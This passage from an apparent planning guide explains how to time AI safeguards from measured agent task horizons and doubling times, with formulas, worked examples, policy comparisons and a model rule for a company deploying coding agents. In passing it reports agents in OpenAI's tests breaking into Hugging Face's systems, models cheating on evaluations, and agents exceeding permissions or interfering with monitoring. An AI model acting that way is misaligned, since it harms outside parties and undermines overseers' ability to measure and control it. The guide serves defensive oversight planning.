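6. Set aside a fixed comparison set of perhaps 50 past tasks, with a saved copy of the files and instructions as they were at the start. Run every new model on all of them, and keep the set private so that developers can't train on it.
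7. Fit METR's curve to the results for each major kind of work, and repeat the measurement every quarter with a new random sample and the same fixed set.

The random sample shows how agents perform on the organization's current work, while the fixed set shows how much the agents have improved. The fixed set only works if the organization keeps easy tasks in it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping easy tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but in a fixed set it would hide the progress a planner wants to measure.

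METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a more controlled version of the fixed comparison. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone did the same task, a change in the mix of work can't explain the difference. An organization would need several such tasks, though, to learn anything about its work in general.

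Small samples are the main weakness of the quarterly measurement. With the slope from OpenAI's October data, one doubling of the horizon raises the success rate on a task only from 50% to 61%. If an organization tests 100 tasks of similar length each quarter, chance alone can shift the difference between two quarters by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide a doubling. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points. A smaller organization should compare results a year apart and rely more on its fixed set, where each model attempts the same tasks.

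### Poor work does not mean little danger

An organization can use its internal horizon to time safeguards that depend on how much useful work agents do, such as scheduled inspections and automated log analysis. The horizon is a poor guide to what an agent could do in an attack.

In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed. Yet the Hugging Face breach came to light in July, and on August 7 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

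Much of what makes office work difficult for agents matters less in an attack. A reviewer may reject working code because it is confusing or doesn't fit the company's plans, but stolen passwords work even if the method used to get them was untidy. An attacker can also check immediately whether a break-in succeeded, and can often try again after a failure. Some of the differences METR describes do apply, because defenders react and one careless step can expose the intruder. Real attacks can therefore be harder than simulated ones, but a firm can't learn how much harder from its agents' success rate on ordinary work.

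A planner should therefore not delay isolation or access limits because agents do poorly at office work.

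## Calculating the lead time and the date to start building

Once an organization has a threshold, a current horizon and a doubling time, it can work out how long it has left. The lead time *L* is the number of doublings still to come, multiplied by the doubling time *D*:

$$L = D \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{threshold}}}{h_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

Work on the safeguard has to start well before that. The planner subtracts the build time *B*, the measurement delay *M* between a model's release and the day its horizon becomes known, and the period *U* in which a developer already uses a new model internally before releasing it. The time left before work must start is

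$$S = L - (B + M + U)$$

and a negative result means that the work is overdue.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company trains its own agents and uses each new model on the company's code before release. It wants scheduled inspections with restore points in place before agents reach a 50% horizon of 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. The best published horizon is 16 hours, so three doublings remain. The company needs seven months to build and test the inspections, and it allows one month for measurement and one for internal use, a total of nine months.

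| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach 128 hours in | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| Work must start in | 1.8 months | 12 months |
| Horizon at which work must start | 23 hours | 52 hours |

The last row comes from setting *S* to zero and solving for the horizon:

$$h_{\text{start}} = \frac{h_{\text{threshold}}}{2^{(B+M+U)/D}}$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 2.5 times in nine months, and 128 hours divided by 2^2.5 is about 23 hours. The company can compare each newly published horizon with that figure without recalculating any dates.

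Overestimating the doubling time does more damage than underestimating it. If the company waits until horizons reach 52 hours and they turn out to double every 3.6 months, it has 4.6 months left for nine months of work. If it starts when horizons reach 23 hours and they double every seven months, the inspections are ready 8.5 months early.

The 16-hour starting point is already out of date, because Faisal reports 40 hours for the latest models. Going from 40 to 128 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or six months at the faster rate. A company with this threshold that started a nine-month project today would finish three months late.

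The formula gives the date when agents will be able to do something, which need not be the date when anyone is harmed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which uses a doubling time of 129 days to study when organizations might build software instead of buying it. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do. With their doubling time, the company in the example would reach its threshold in 12.7 months.

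### Delays before anyone knows the horizon

The lead time starts on the measured model's release date, so a planner who reads the horizon a month later has one month less of it left. In theory, METR can finish an evaluation's roughly 1,000 runs in about a day, but the testing infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review any runs that look like cheating. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release and Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days.

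The delay can also be far longer than a month. METR warned about its old suite in May 2026 and released the new one in November, leaving planners without a dependable figure for the strongest models for more than six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow by 1.8 doublings in that time. When measurements stop, a planner should therefore keep moving the estimate forward along the trend rather than rely on the last published figure.

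METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so public charts leave out the time a developer spends using the model internally before release. A developer knows how long that period is for its own models, but an outsider has to assume a figure. For a firm that only buys agents, the period is zero when the safeguard applies to its own agents, because the firm can't run a model that nobody sells yet. The period is not zero for defenses against other people's agents, since a developer's internal agents can reach outside systems, as when agents running in OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face's systems.

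### When an error in the rate matters more than an error in the level

Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which a twofold error in the doubling time moves the forecast date much more than a twofold error in the starting horizon. They started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and used a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon, which they count as 167 working hours, was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, all eight doublings would take twice as long and the date would slip by another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling and the date would slip by only 0.6 years.

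A planner is usually much closer to the threshold than that, and an error in the current horizon can then matter more than an error in the doubling time. With *n* doublings left, a doubling time that is wrong by a fraction *r* moves the date by *r* × *n* doubling times. An error of *m* doublings in the current horizon moves it by *m* doubling times. The error in the doubling time matters more only when *r* × *n* is larger than *m*.

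In the example, the threshold is three doublings away (*n* = 3). ErnestScribbler found that human testers differed by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the level is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by 4.3 months at the faster rate. The doubling time would have to be wrong by 40% to move the date as far. METR's confidence interval for growth since 2023 is only about a fifth either way, which moves the date by about two months. For a planner who trusts that interval, an error in the level matters more than an error in the rate until the threshold is more than six doublings away. But for a planner who can't decide between doubling times of 3.6 and seven months, the rate alone makes the date uncertain by 10.2 months.

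Whether the level error matters depends on how the company set its threshold. If the company's rule takes effect when METR reports 128 hours, an error that lengthens every human time by the same factor has no effect, because it raises the threshold by that factor too. If staff arrived at 128 hours by timing their own three-week projects, the error has its full effect.

#### The rate may be changing now

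Kwa and colleagues expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, so horizons would grow from there to one month sooner. The worked example, which runs from 16 to 128 hours, passes through that range.

Some evidence suggests that this acceleration has begun. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the change to October 2025. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor of two (or by METR's range of 1.3 to 3) from the current doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach the company's threshold in 5.4 months, with a range of 3.6 to 8.3. Nine months of work would finish too late in every case. This calculation may count some of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month figure comes from recent models. METR also writes that much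 of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The estimate justifies giving a faster rate some weight, but not making it the central case.

#### The gap between benchmarks and real work

The correction is far larger if the company states its threshold in terms of its own work. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons equals five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster rate. The crossing would then be 29 months away instead of 10.8, and the company could wait another 20 months to start building.

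This input moves the date more than any other, and in the dangerous direction. Given the doubts about Naam's estimate, the company should measure its own internal horizon before relying on any of those 18 months.

#### Agents that split up long projects

A safeguard might also be needed before agents reach its threshold. Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A month-long project can be split into pieces for different people, while debugging a single failing test is hard to share. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign work while others carried it out, and together they could keep working on projects of almost any size. A safeguard meant for 128-hour projects would then be needed at 80 hours, which is 2.4 months earlier at the faster rate.

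Cotra thinks splitting a long project among agents probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A company can test the idea cheaply by giving a team of agents one project much longer than any single agent's task horizon.

### From one date to a range of dates

A small simulation can combine these errors into a range. For each run, it draws a doubling time and an error in the current horizon, then applies the lead-time formula. The probabilities below are illustrative, and a planner should replace them:

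- The doubling time is 1.8 months with a probability of 10%, 3 months with 20%, 3.6 months with 40%, 4.3 months with 20% and 7 months with 10%.
- The error in the horizon follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, so the true value lies within a factor of two of the published one about two thirds of the time.

With only five doubling times, it is possible to add up the probabilities exactly instead of drawing random numbers. These are the results for the worked example, without any gap between benchmarks and real work:

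| Chance that agents have reached 128 hours | Months from now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 25% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 10.6 |
| 75% | 14.0 |
| 90% | 18.0 |

The median is close to the original 10.8 months, but accounting for the range changes the decision about when to start. If the company starts its nine-month project today, it still has a 36% chance of finishing too late. If it waits the 1.8 months that the simple calculation seemed to allow, the chance rises to 51%.

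Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the current horizon. With the doubling time fixed at 3.6 months, the middle 80% of outcomes would still run from 6.2 to 15.4 months. Measuring today's models more accurately would therefore narrow the range more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

The weights are a matter of judgment and can't be determined by resampling. Kwa and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculated when horizons would reach one month. They thought most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones, but their results left out both. A planner who accounts only for measurement error will therefore get a range that is too narrow.

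The early end of the range does not depend too heavily on the weight of the fastest case. If the company gives a 1.8-month doubling time no weight and moves its 10% to the central case, the 10th percentile rises from 5.2 to 6.2 months. If it doubles that weight to 20% by taking 10% from the central case, the 10th percentile falls to 4.6 months. The nine-month project would finish too late in all three cases.

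### Choosing a readiness date when lateness costs more

Finishing a safeguard a month late is usually worse than finishing it a month early, because the organization is exposed until the safeguard is ready. The median would be the right target only if the two were equally bad.

Suppose the company considers moving its readiness date back by a month. If agents cross the threshold after that month, the company saves the cost of running the safeguard before anyone needed it. If they have already crossed, it pays for another month of exposure. The best date is the one at which the two expected amounts are equal. Let *F* be the probability that agents cross the threshold before the readiness date. Then

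$$(1-F)\,c_{\text{early}} = F\,c_{\text{late}} \quad\text{so}\quad F = \frac{c_{\text{early}}}{c_{\text{early}} + c_{\text{late}}}$$

Suppose the inspections cost $100,000 a month in staff time and slower projects. Once agents have passed the threshold, each month without inspections carries a 3% chance of a failure that costs $30 million, an expected loss of $900,000. Each month late therefore costs nine times as much as each month early, and *F* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The company should be ready by the 10th percentile, 5.2 months from now, so it should have started building 3.8 months ago.

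If finishing late cost only three times as much as finishing early, the target would be the 25th percentile, 7.6 months from now, and the company would still have needed to start 1.4 months ago. If the two cost the same, the company could wait 1.6 months before starting.

The same rule applies to the gap between benchmarks and real work. Suppose the company is 80% confident that a 33-fold gap applies to its threshold and sees a 20% chance of no gap. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the readiness date is still only about ten and a half months from now, even though assuming the gap would put it more than two years away. This is because nearly all the early outcomes occur in the case with no gap. The company would need to be very sure of the gap before it could safely rely on it.

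The formula assumes that each additional month of lateness costs the same. That is reasonable for mistakes a company can repair, but much less so for a harm that could end the company. If a failure would mostly hurt customers or strangers, the cost of lateness should include their losses too. Otherwise, the formula will give a date that suits only the company.

An organization that is behind schedule can also postpone the crossing. A firm that buys its agents can keep using the older model, or give the new one only short tasks, until the safeguard works. The firm loses productivity by waiting, and it should weigh that loss against the risk of giving the new model longer tasks without the safeguard.

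### New models arrive in jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but the best published horizon stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps when a new model comes out. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed that progress that year had included no very large jumps, despite a big increase in reinforcement learning. Six months later, the horizon rose by 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. At the trend rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have risen by 0.7 doublings.

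The measurement was very uncertain, but Cotra notes that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

A jump of that size would leave the company too little time to build its safeguards. Suppose it plans to start when the published horizon reaches 23 hours. The best figure stays at 16 hours for two and a half months, and then a new model arrives at 38. Because no model had a horizon near 23 hours, the company starts late, when agents are only 1.7 doublings from the threshold. It has a little over six months to do nine months of work.

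It could have avoided part of the problem by starting work on the date the trend projected, 1.8 months after the 16-hour model came out, even though no published horizon had reached 23 hours by then. Work should begin on the projected date or when a published horizon reaches that length, whichever comes first.

That would not be enough for the largest jumps. Claude Mythos Preview mastered eight-hour hacking tasks about 15 months earlier than AISI's trend predicted. A planner can only prepare for an error that large by having the cheaper safeguards ready long before they seem necessary.

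Jumps in task horizon also affect what the company has to build, because the first model past 128 hours is unlikely to be only just past it. Another jump like the one to Opus 4.6 would raise a 100-hour horizon to 240 hours. The company should therefore test its inspections on projects about twice as long as the threshold.

### How long real safeguards take to build

Build time is the only input an organization can look up in its own records, but few figures have been published. Most of the evidence is about protecting model weights, and much of that work takes longer than any lead time in the example.

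RAND, an American research organization, argued in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that if AI improved quickly over the next few years, developers would need to start investing immediately to be secure enough. The report sorts defenses into five levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to hold off criminal groups, and level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on the parts of level 5 that organizations must plan years in advance, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing in-house skills.

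Most developers still need to move up several levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that companies do not publish this information.

The start formula shows what such build times mean for the 128-hour threshold:

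| Build time plus delays | Start at this horizon (3.6 months per doubling) | Start at this horizon (7 months per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 98 hours | 112 hours |
| 3 months | 72 hours | 95 hours |
| 9 months | 23 hours | 52 hours |
| 2 years | 1.3 hours | 12 hours |

A two-year project would have had to start when the task horizon was 1.3 hours, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025. Even at the slower rate, it would have had to start at 12 hours, which Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. A horizon forecast is of little use for deciding when to start building safeguards of this kind, because work has to begin while the dangerous capability still looks remote.

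*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes AI companies with fewer than 30 employees that have reached the frontier of research. Painter, METR's policy director, was told that meeting the security requirements might mean halting all other work and moving the whole team onto security. For a company that small, the build time depends on what other work it is willing to stop. Painter adds that security could one day become the bottleneck in developing more capable models.

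*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Six weeks is about 0.4 task-horizon doublings at the current rate. It is a poor estimate of how long the whole upgrade takes, because Anthropic had been working on security for years and the delay covers only the last part. The lead-time formula treats the date of the next model as fixed, but here a developer adjusted that date to fit the safeguard.

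Evaluation suites also take a long time to replace. METR published Time Horizon 2 nine months after describing the previous suite as nearly saturated. A company that plans to build its own tests for a threshold should include that work in the build time.

The organization's own past projects are the best guide to the lead time for approval rules, log analysis or inspections. A planner can record how long the last few changes of similar size took, from the decision to the day the system passed its tests, including purchasing, legal review and staff training. The original schedules are less useful because they leave out overruns. In the worked example, a three-month overrun does as much harm as an error of 0.8 doublings in the horizon.

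#### Can agents shorten the build time?

If agents can soon complete three-week software projects, they can presumably help build the safeguards too. Malo and colleagues describe 12 applications whose public development took 12 days in total with coding agents. But these were early versions, and nobody had verified that they were complete or reliable, as safeguards need to be.

Agents will therefore probably save only part of the building time. Suppose the company spends three of its seven months of building on programming and the other four on testing, approvals and training. If agents cut the programming to one month, the total including delays falls from nine months to seven, and the company can start work when the task horizon reaches 33 hours instead of 23. It should be slower to cut the testing, because the inspections exist to catch agents' mistakes, and agents that test the inspections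 may miss the same mistakes.

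## Writing the estimate into rules for review and action

A start date helps only if somebody has to act on it. To turn an estimate into a rule, a planner writes down the trigger, the action it requires, the deadline, the person who decides whether the trigger has been met, and the date of the next review. For example, the head of engineering would have to start building an inspection system within two weeks after METR publishes a 50% horizon of 24 hours or more for any model on sale. The head of security would decide whether a published figure meets the trigger and check the numbers again on the first of each month.

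Few published policies are this definite. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and they often don't make clear who makes the final decision. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so their practice may be better. Loose wording also lets them adapt to risks they can't yet describe. But if staff have to negotiate each time whether to act, they use up the lead time the forecast gave them.

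### What sets off a new round of tests

Some policies require new tests after a fixed increase in computing power or a fixed period. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are behind the leaders, includes both requirements. Once a developer's models pass a basic capability level, the developer tests any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. It also tests at least every six months. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training algorithms.

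The compute step depends on ability rising predictably with effective compute. In the example Anthropic uses to define its threshold for automated research, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. The six-month limit would take effect before then. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would double twice in those 7.6 months. METR includes the six-month limit because developers can improve a model after its main training.

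OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Tying the trigger to the stage of training makes reviews more frequent when a developer trains more often, but it assumes that a model's abilities won't jump too far between reviews.

A firm that buys its agents can't see any of this, but it can run its tests whenever a vendor releases a new model or its own staff ask to give agents wider access.

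### Is a review every three or six months enough?

The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes between two reviews.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 102 |

When task horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 between reviews held six months apart. Limiting growth to that factor today requires a review about every three months.

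Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. After one round finished three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The concern was reasonable, because rushed tests can miss a model's abilities. But METR can evaluate a model within weeks, so a careful test every quarter is feasible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. The latest report may therefore be seven months out of date just before the next one comes out, which is almost two doublings of the task horizon. Extra reports reduce this gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally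 could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Thirty days is about a quarter of a doubling, but the policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

Six months is too long to wait between reviews if only the calendar triggers them. A full review every three months is acceptable if each major release also triggers a check.

A company that reviews horizons less often also has to start work at a lower horizon. If it checks every three months, it may learn of a change three months late, which has the same effect as adding three months to the build. In the earlier example, with nine months of work and delays before a 128-hour threshold, the company had to start at 23 hours. With the wait between reviews included, it has to start at 19 hours if it checks every month, 13 if it checks every three months and 7 if it checks every six. Moving from quarterly to monthly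 checks saves two months, and reading a published chart every month takes much less work than building the safeguard two months faster.

### Buffers and early-warning thresholds

A safety buffer is the gap between the most capable model a developer has shown to be safe and the point where models become dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. A buffer also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, but at twice that pace it lasts less than five.

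A buffer is easier to calculate in doublings. Suppose a company needs three months to build a safeguard, new horizon estimates take a month to appear, and staff check them monthly. Together, these delays can total five months, or 1.4 doublings at the current rate. Adding one doubling for measurement error gives 2.4, so if the safeguard must be ready before the horizon reaches 128 hours, work has to start when it reaches about 24 hours.

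An early-warning threshold uses a similar gap to reduce testing. In METR's template, the threshold is a benchmark score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The developer also publishes its best estimate of what a model with that capability would score, so outsiders can see how wide the gap is. The threshold fails if models cross the whole gap between one test and the next. Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which suggests that a gap narrower than that is unsafe.

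### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

METR's template also requires safeguards when a developer lacks reasonably strong evidence that a model does *not* have a dangerous capability. The developer must halt further frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting its tests, that security matches the model's abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which strengthened safeguards in August 2026 on preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" its Critical level for cybersecurity.

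This approach needs no forecast, so it still works if progress is faster than anyone expected. But it assumes that testers can keep finding tasks that models fail, and Painter warned in 2025 that this was becoming harder for almost every kind of risk. Once testers can no longer show that a model lacks the ability, every new model triggers the safeguard, which becomes permanent.

A developer can limit the work involved by adopting the least demanding part of a requirement early. When Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing a report takes far less work than putting the full set of protections in place.

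### What outside rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, explicitly requires signatories to forecast. Signatories define risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must provide "estimates of timelines" for when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories must justify it and explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

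The Code also requires signatories to take measures when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, even if it is still acceptable today. The rule doesn't define "soon", but it should cover at least the time needed to build the safeguard plus delays, because any shorter warning would leave the safeguard unfinished. Signatories also need a safety margin that accounts for improvements after testing and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose last forecast was one doubling too low would have good reason to add a doubling to its margin.

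Signatories review their whole framework at least every 12 months, and at the current rate horizons would grow tenfold in that time. They usually update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. These intervals alone would be far too long, but signatories must act sooner if a model's capabilities have changed materially or are about to.

Published estimates are hard to find. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Anthropic's own policy gives no dates for its thresholds, and the company covers legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents. A sample framework from METR (2025) has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", but it is a template for companies to adapt. Signatories have discussed combining their estimates into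 an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Such a forecast would be especially useful to firms that buy agents, since they know nothing about developers' unreleased models.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The provision, quoted in METR's comparison of policies, does not require developers to estimate when a model will reach those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may discourage developers from making precise commitments, because vague ones are harder to break.

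None of these duties applies to a company that only deploys agents. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### When the measurement fails, is late or has no upper bound

A rule should state in advance how to handle gaps in measurement like the one from May to November 2026. If a measurement is only late, the planner should project the last dependable figure forward. If the result is a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", the planner should use the bound or the projected figure, whichever is higher.

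A failed measurement is harder to write a rule for. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. If this happens, a company can assume that agents have crossed the threshold, use another indicator, or rely on expert judgment.

#### Assuming that agents have crossed the threshold

This default protects the company while it waits, and it gives anyone who wants the restrictions lifted a reason to pay for a better test. But the restrictions may be needless, and they can be expensive. At the 20% overhead that Constantin reports, a year of OpenAI's new monitoring uses as much computing as ten weeks of normal work.

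In the earlier cost example, a month of inspections costs $100,000 and a month without them after the threshold costs $900,000. Suppose the last dependable horizon was 16 hours and six months have passed. The same illustrative probabilities as before give a 14% chance that agents have reached the 128-hour threshold. Inspecting for another month wastes $86,000 on average, while not inspecting costs $126,000. The company should therefore act as if agents have crossed the threshold, even though they probably haven't.

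As in the earlier calculation, the two costs are equal when the chance reaches 10%, which is 5.2 months after the 16-hour figure. If the last figure was 40 hours, the chance reaches 10% after only 1.3 months. A company can therefore work out in advance how long it can safely go without a new measurement.

The calculation leaves out repeated false alarms. Staff who see no reason for a restriction may find ways around it, which would make the next restriction less effective too. If the required safeguard hasn't been built yet, the rule also has to specify a temporary restriction, such as giving agents only short tasks.

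#### Using a second indicator

A company can also track metrics that don't depend on a task suite. Painter suggested basing triggers on usage data or incident reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose such metrics for AI developers. They consider it easiest to start with lists of what AI systems have permission to do, records of AI use in high-stakes decisions, and data on how researchers spend their time. Counting cases in which AI systems subvert controls takes more effort, and looking back at how well human oversight worked takes the most.

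A software company could collect most of this about its own coding agents, and the data would reflect its real work. But these metrics mostly measure how the company uses its agents and what has already gone wrong, not what the agents could do, and the first recorded incident may be a serious one. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. For example, they would be concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time.

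#### Relying on expert judgment

Experts can weigh evidence that no formula includes, as METR did with Sol. They also decide quickly, and they can spare a company restrictions that no informed person thinks necessary.

The main objection is that the experts often work for the company that wants to use the model, and outsiders can't easily check their reasoning. Few AI companies have described anyone whose job is to challenge the experts' judgment. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and found a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

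If the measurement fails and the potential harm is irreversible, the company should immediately assume the threshold has been crossed. For other harms, it can rely on projections and secondary indicators for a limited time before making the same assumption. Experts should be free to tighten restrictions at any time but should need new evidence to loosen them.

### A model rule for a company that deploys coding agents

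This example is for a hypothetical 400-person company that buys coding agents and uses them on its own product. The named decision-maker and the regular forecasts to the chief executive come from METR's template. The EU Code is the source of the principle that the person who monitors a risk should not also run the business activity that creates it. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Whatever the forecast, a person approves every agent action that deletes data, spends money or releases code to customers. Each agent works in isolation from other systems and has only the access its current job requires.
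2. The head of security decides whether a condition in this rule holds. This person does not manage any team that relies on the agents, and has a named deputy.
3. On the first working day of each month, the head of security records the longest 50% horizon METR has published on Time Horizon 2 and moves it forward to that day at 3.6 months per doubling. The chief executive receives the result and the projected date for 128 hours.
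4. The company acts on these observations:

| Observation | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A team wants a new model or wider access for its agents | Test the agent on the company's fixed set of past tasks, in a copy of the system | Before the change |
| The recorded or projected horizon reaches 24 hours | The head of engineering builds scheduled inspections with restore points | Start within two weeks, finish within three months |
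| The recorded or projected horizon reaches 64 hours | Inspect after every eight hours' worth of human work. If inspections aren't ready, limit agents to two-hour tasks that a person checks | Same day |
| Checking agents' work takes over 80% of reviewers' time for two weeks | Run fewer agents and set up automated log analysis | Five working days |
| An agent exceeds its permissions or interferes with monitoring | Cut off its access and search the logs for similar cases | Immediately |

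5. If a new horizon is only a lower bound, the company uses the bound or the projection, whichever is higher. If the way METR scores cheating changes the result by more than one doubling, the company uses the projection. After six weeks without a dependable figure, it acts as if the horizon had reached 64 hours. The head of security can extend this period once, by four weeks, if agents have not improved on the fixed tasks and have caused no incidents that quarter.
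6. A restriction adopted under point 5 ends when a dependable measurement shows a horizon below 64 hours.
7. Only the chief executive can postpone an action, in writing and for at most 30 days. The board receives the reasons within a week. Nobody can postpone the response to an agent that exceeds its permissions.
8. The head of security reviews the whole rule every three months, and within two weeks of a serious incident, a new METR task suite or a revised doubling time. The next review is on March 1, 2027.

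The 64-hour line is set one doubling below the 128-hour threshold to allow for measurement error. The six-week period in point 5 comes from the 1.3 months calculated for a last figure of 40 hours, so the company should recalculate it at each review.

The latest models have time horizons of about 40 hours, so a company that adopted this rule today would have to start developing the inspections immediately. The trend would reach 64 hours in 2.4 months, so even if the three-month project ran on schedule, agents would be limited to short tasks for its last two or three weeks.

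Point 7 matters because pressure to make exceptions is strongest when a competitor has already gone ahead. Some developers' policies have "marginal-risk" clauses for when competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems. The EU's AI Office told signatories in July that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A 30-day limit lets the company make an exception without it becoming normal practice.

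## How past horizon forecasts turned out

The model rule extrapolates from the last published horizon, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months, so it is only as good as forecasts of that kind. Several forecasters have published such forecasts since March 2025, and we can check them against METR's later measurements.

An error in doublings is the number of doublings between the predicted and measured horizons on the same date. An error in months is how many months before or after that date the forecast trend reaches the measured horizon. The latest model available for comparison is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. Malo and colleagues list it as a September 2026 release, and the calculations assume the middle of the month. METR measured it on a newer task suite than the early forecasters used. The January 2026 change of suite lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon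 by 0.6 doublings, so errors smaller than that may come from the change in tasks.

### METR's March 2025 trend

When METR published its original paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. The paper gave a doubling time of seven months but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR later described that alternative as a four-month doubling time. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, the two rates predict these horizons:

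| Model | Released | At 7 months per doubling | At 4 months per doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.3 hours | 21 hours | about 40 hours |

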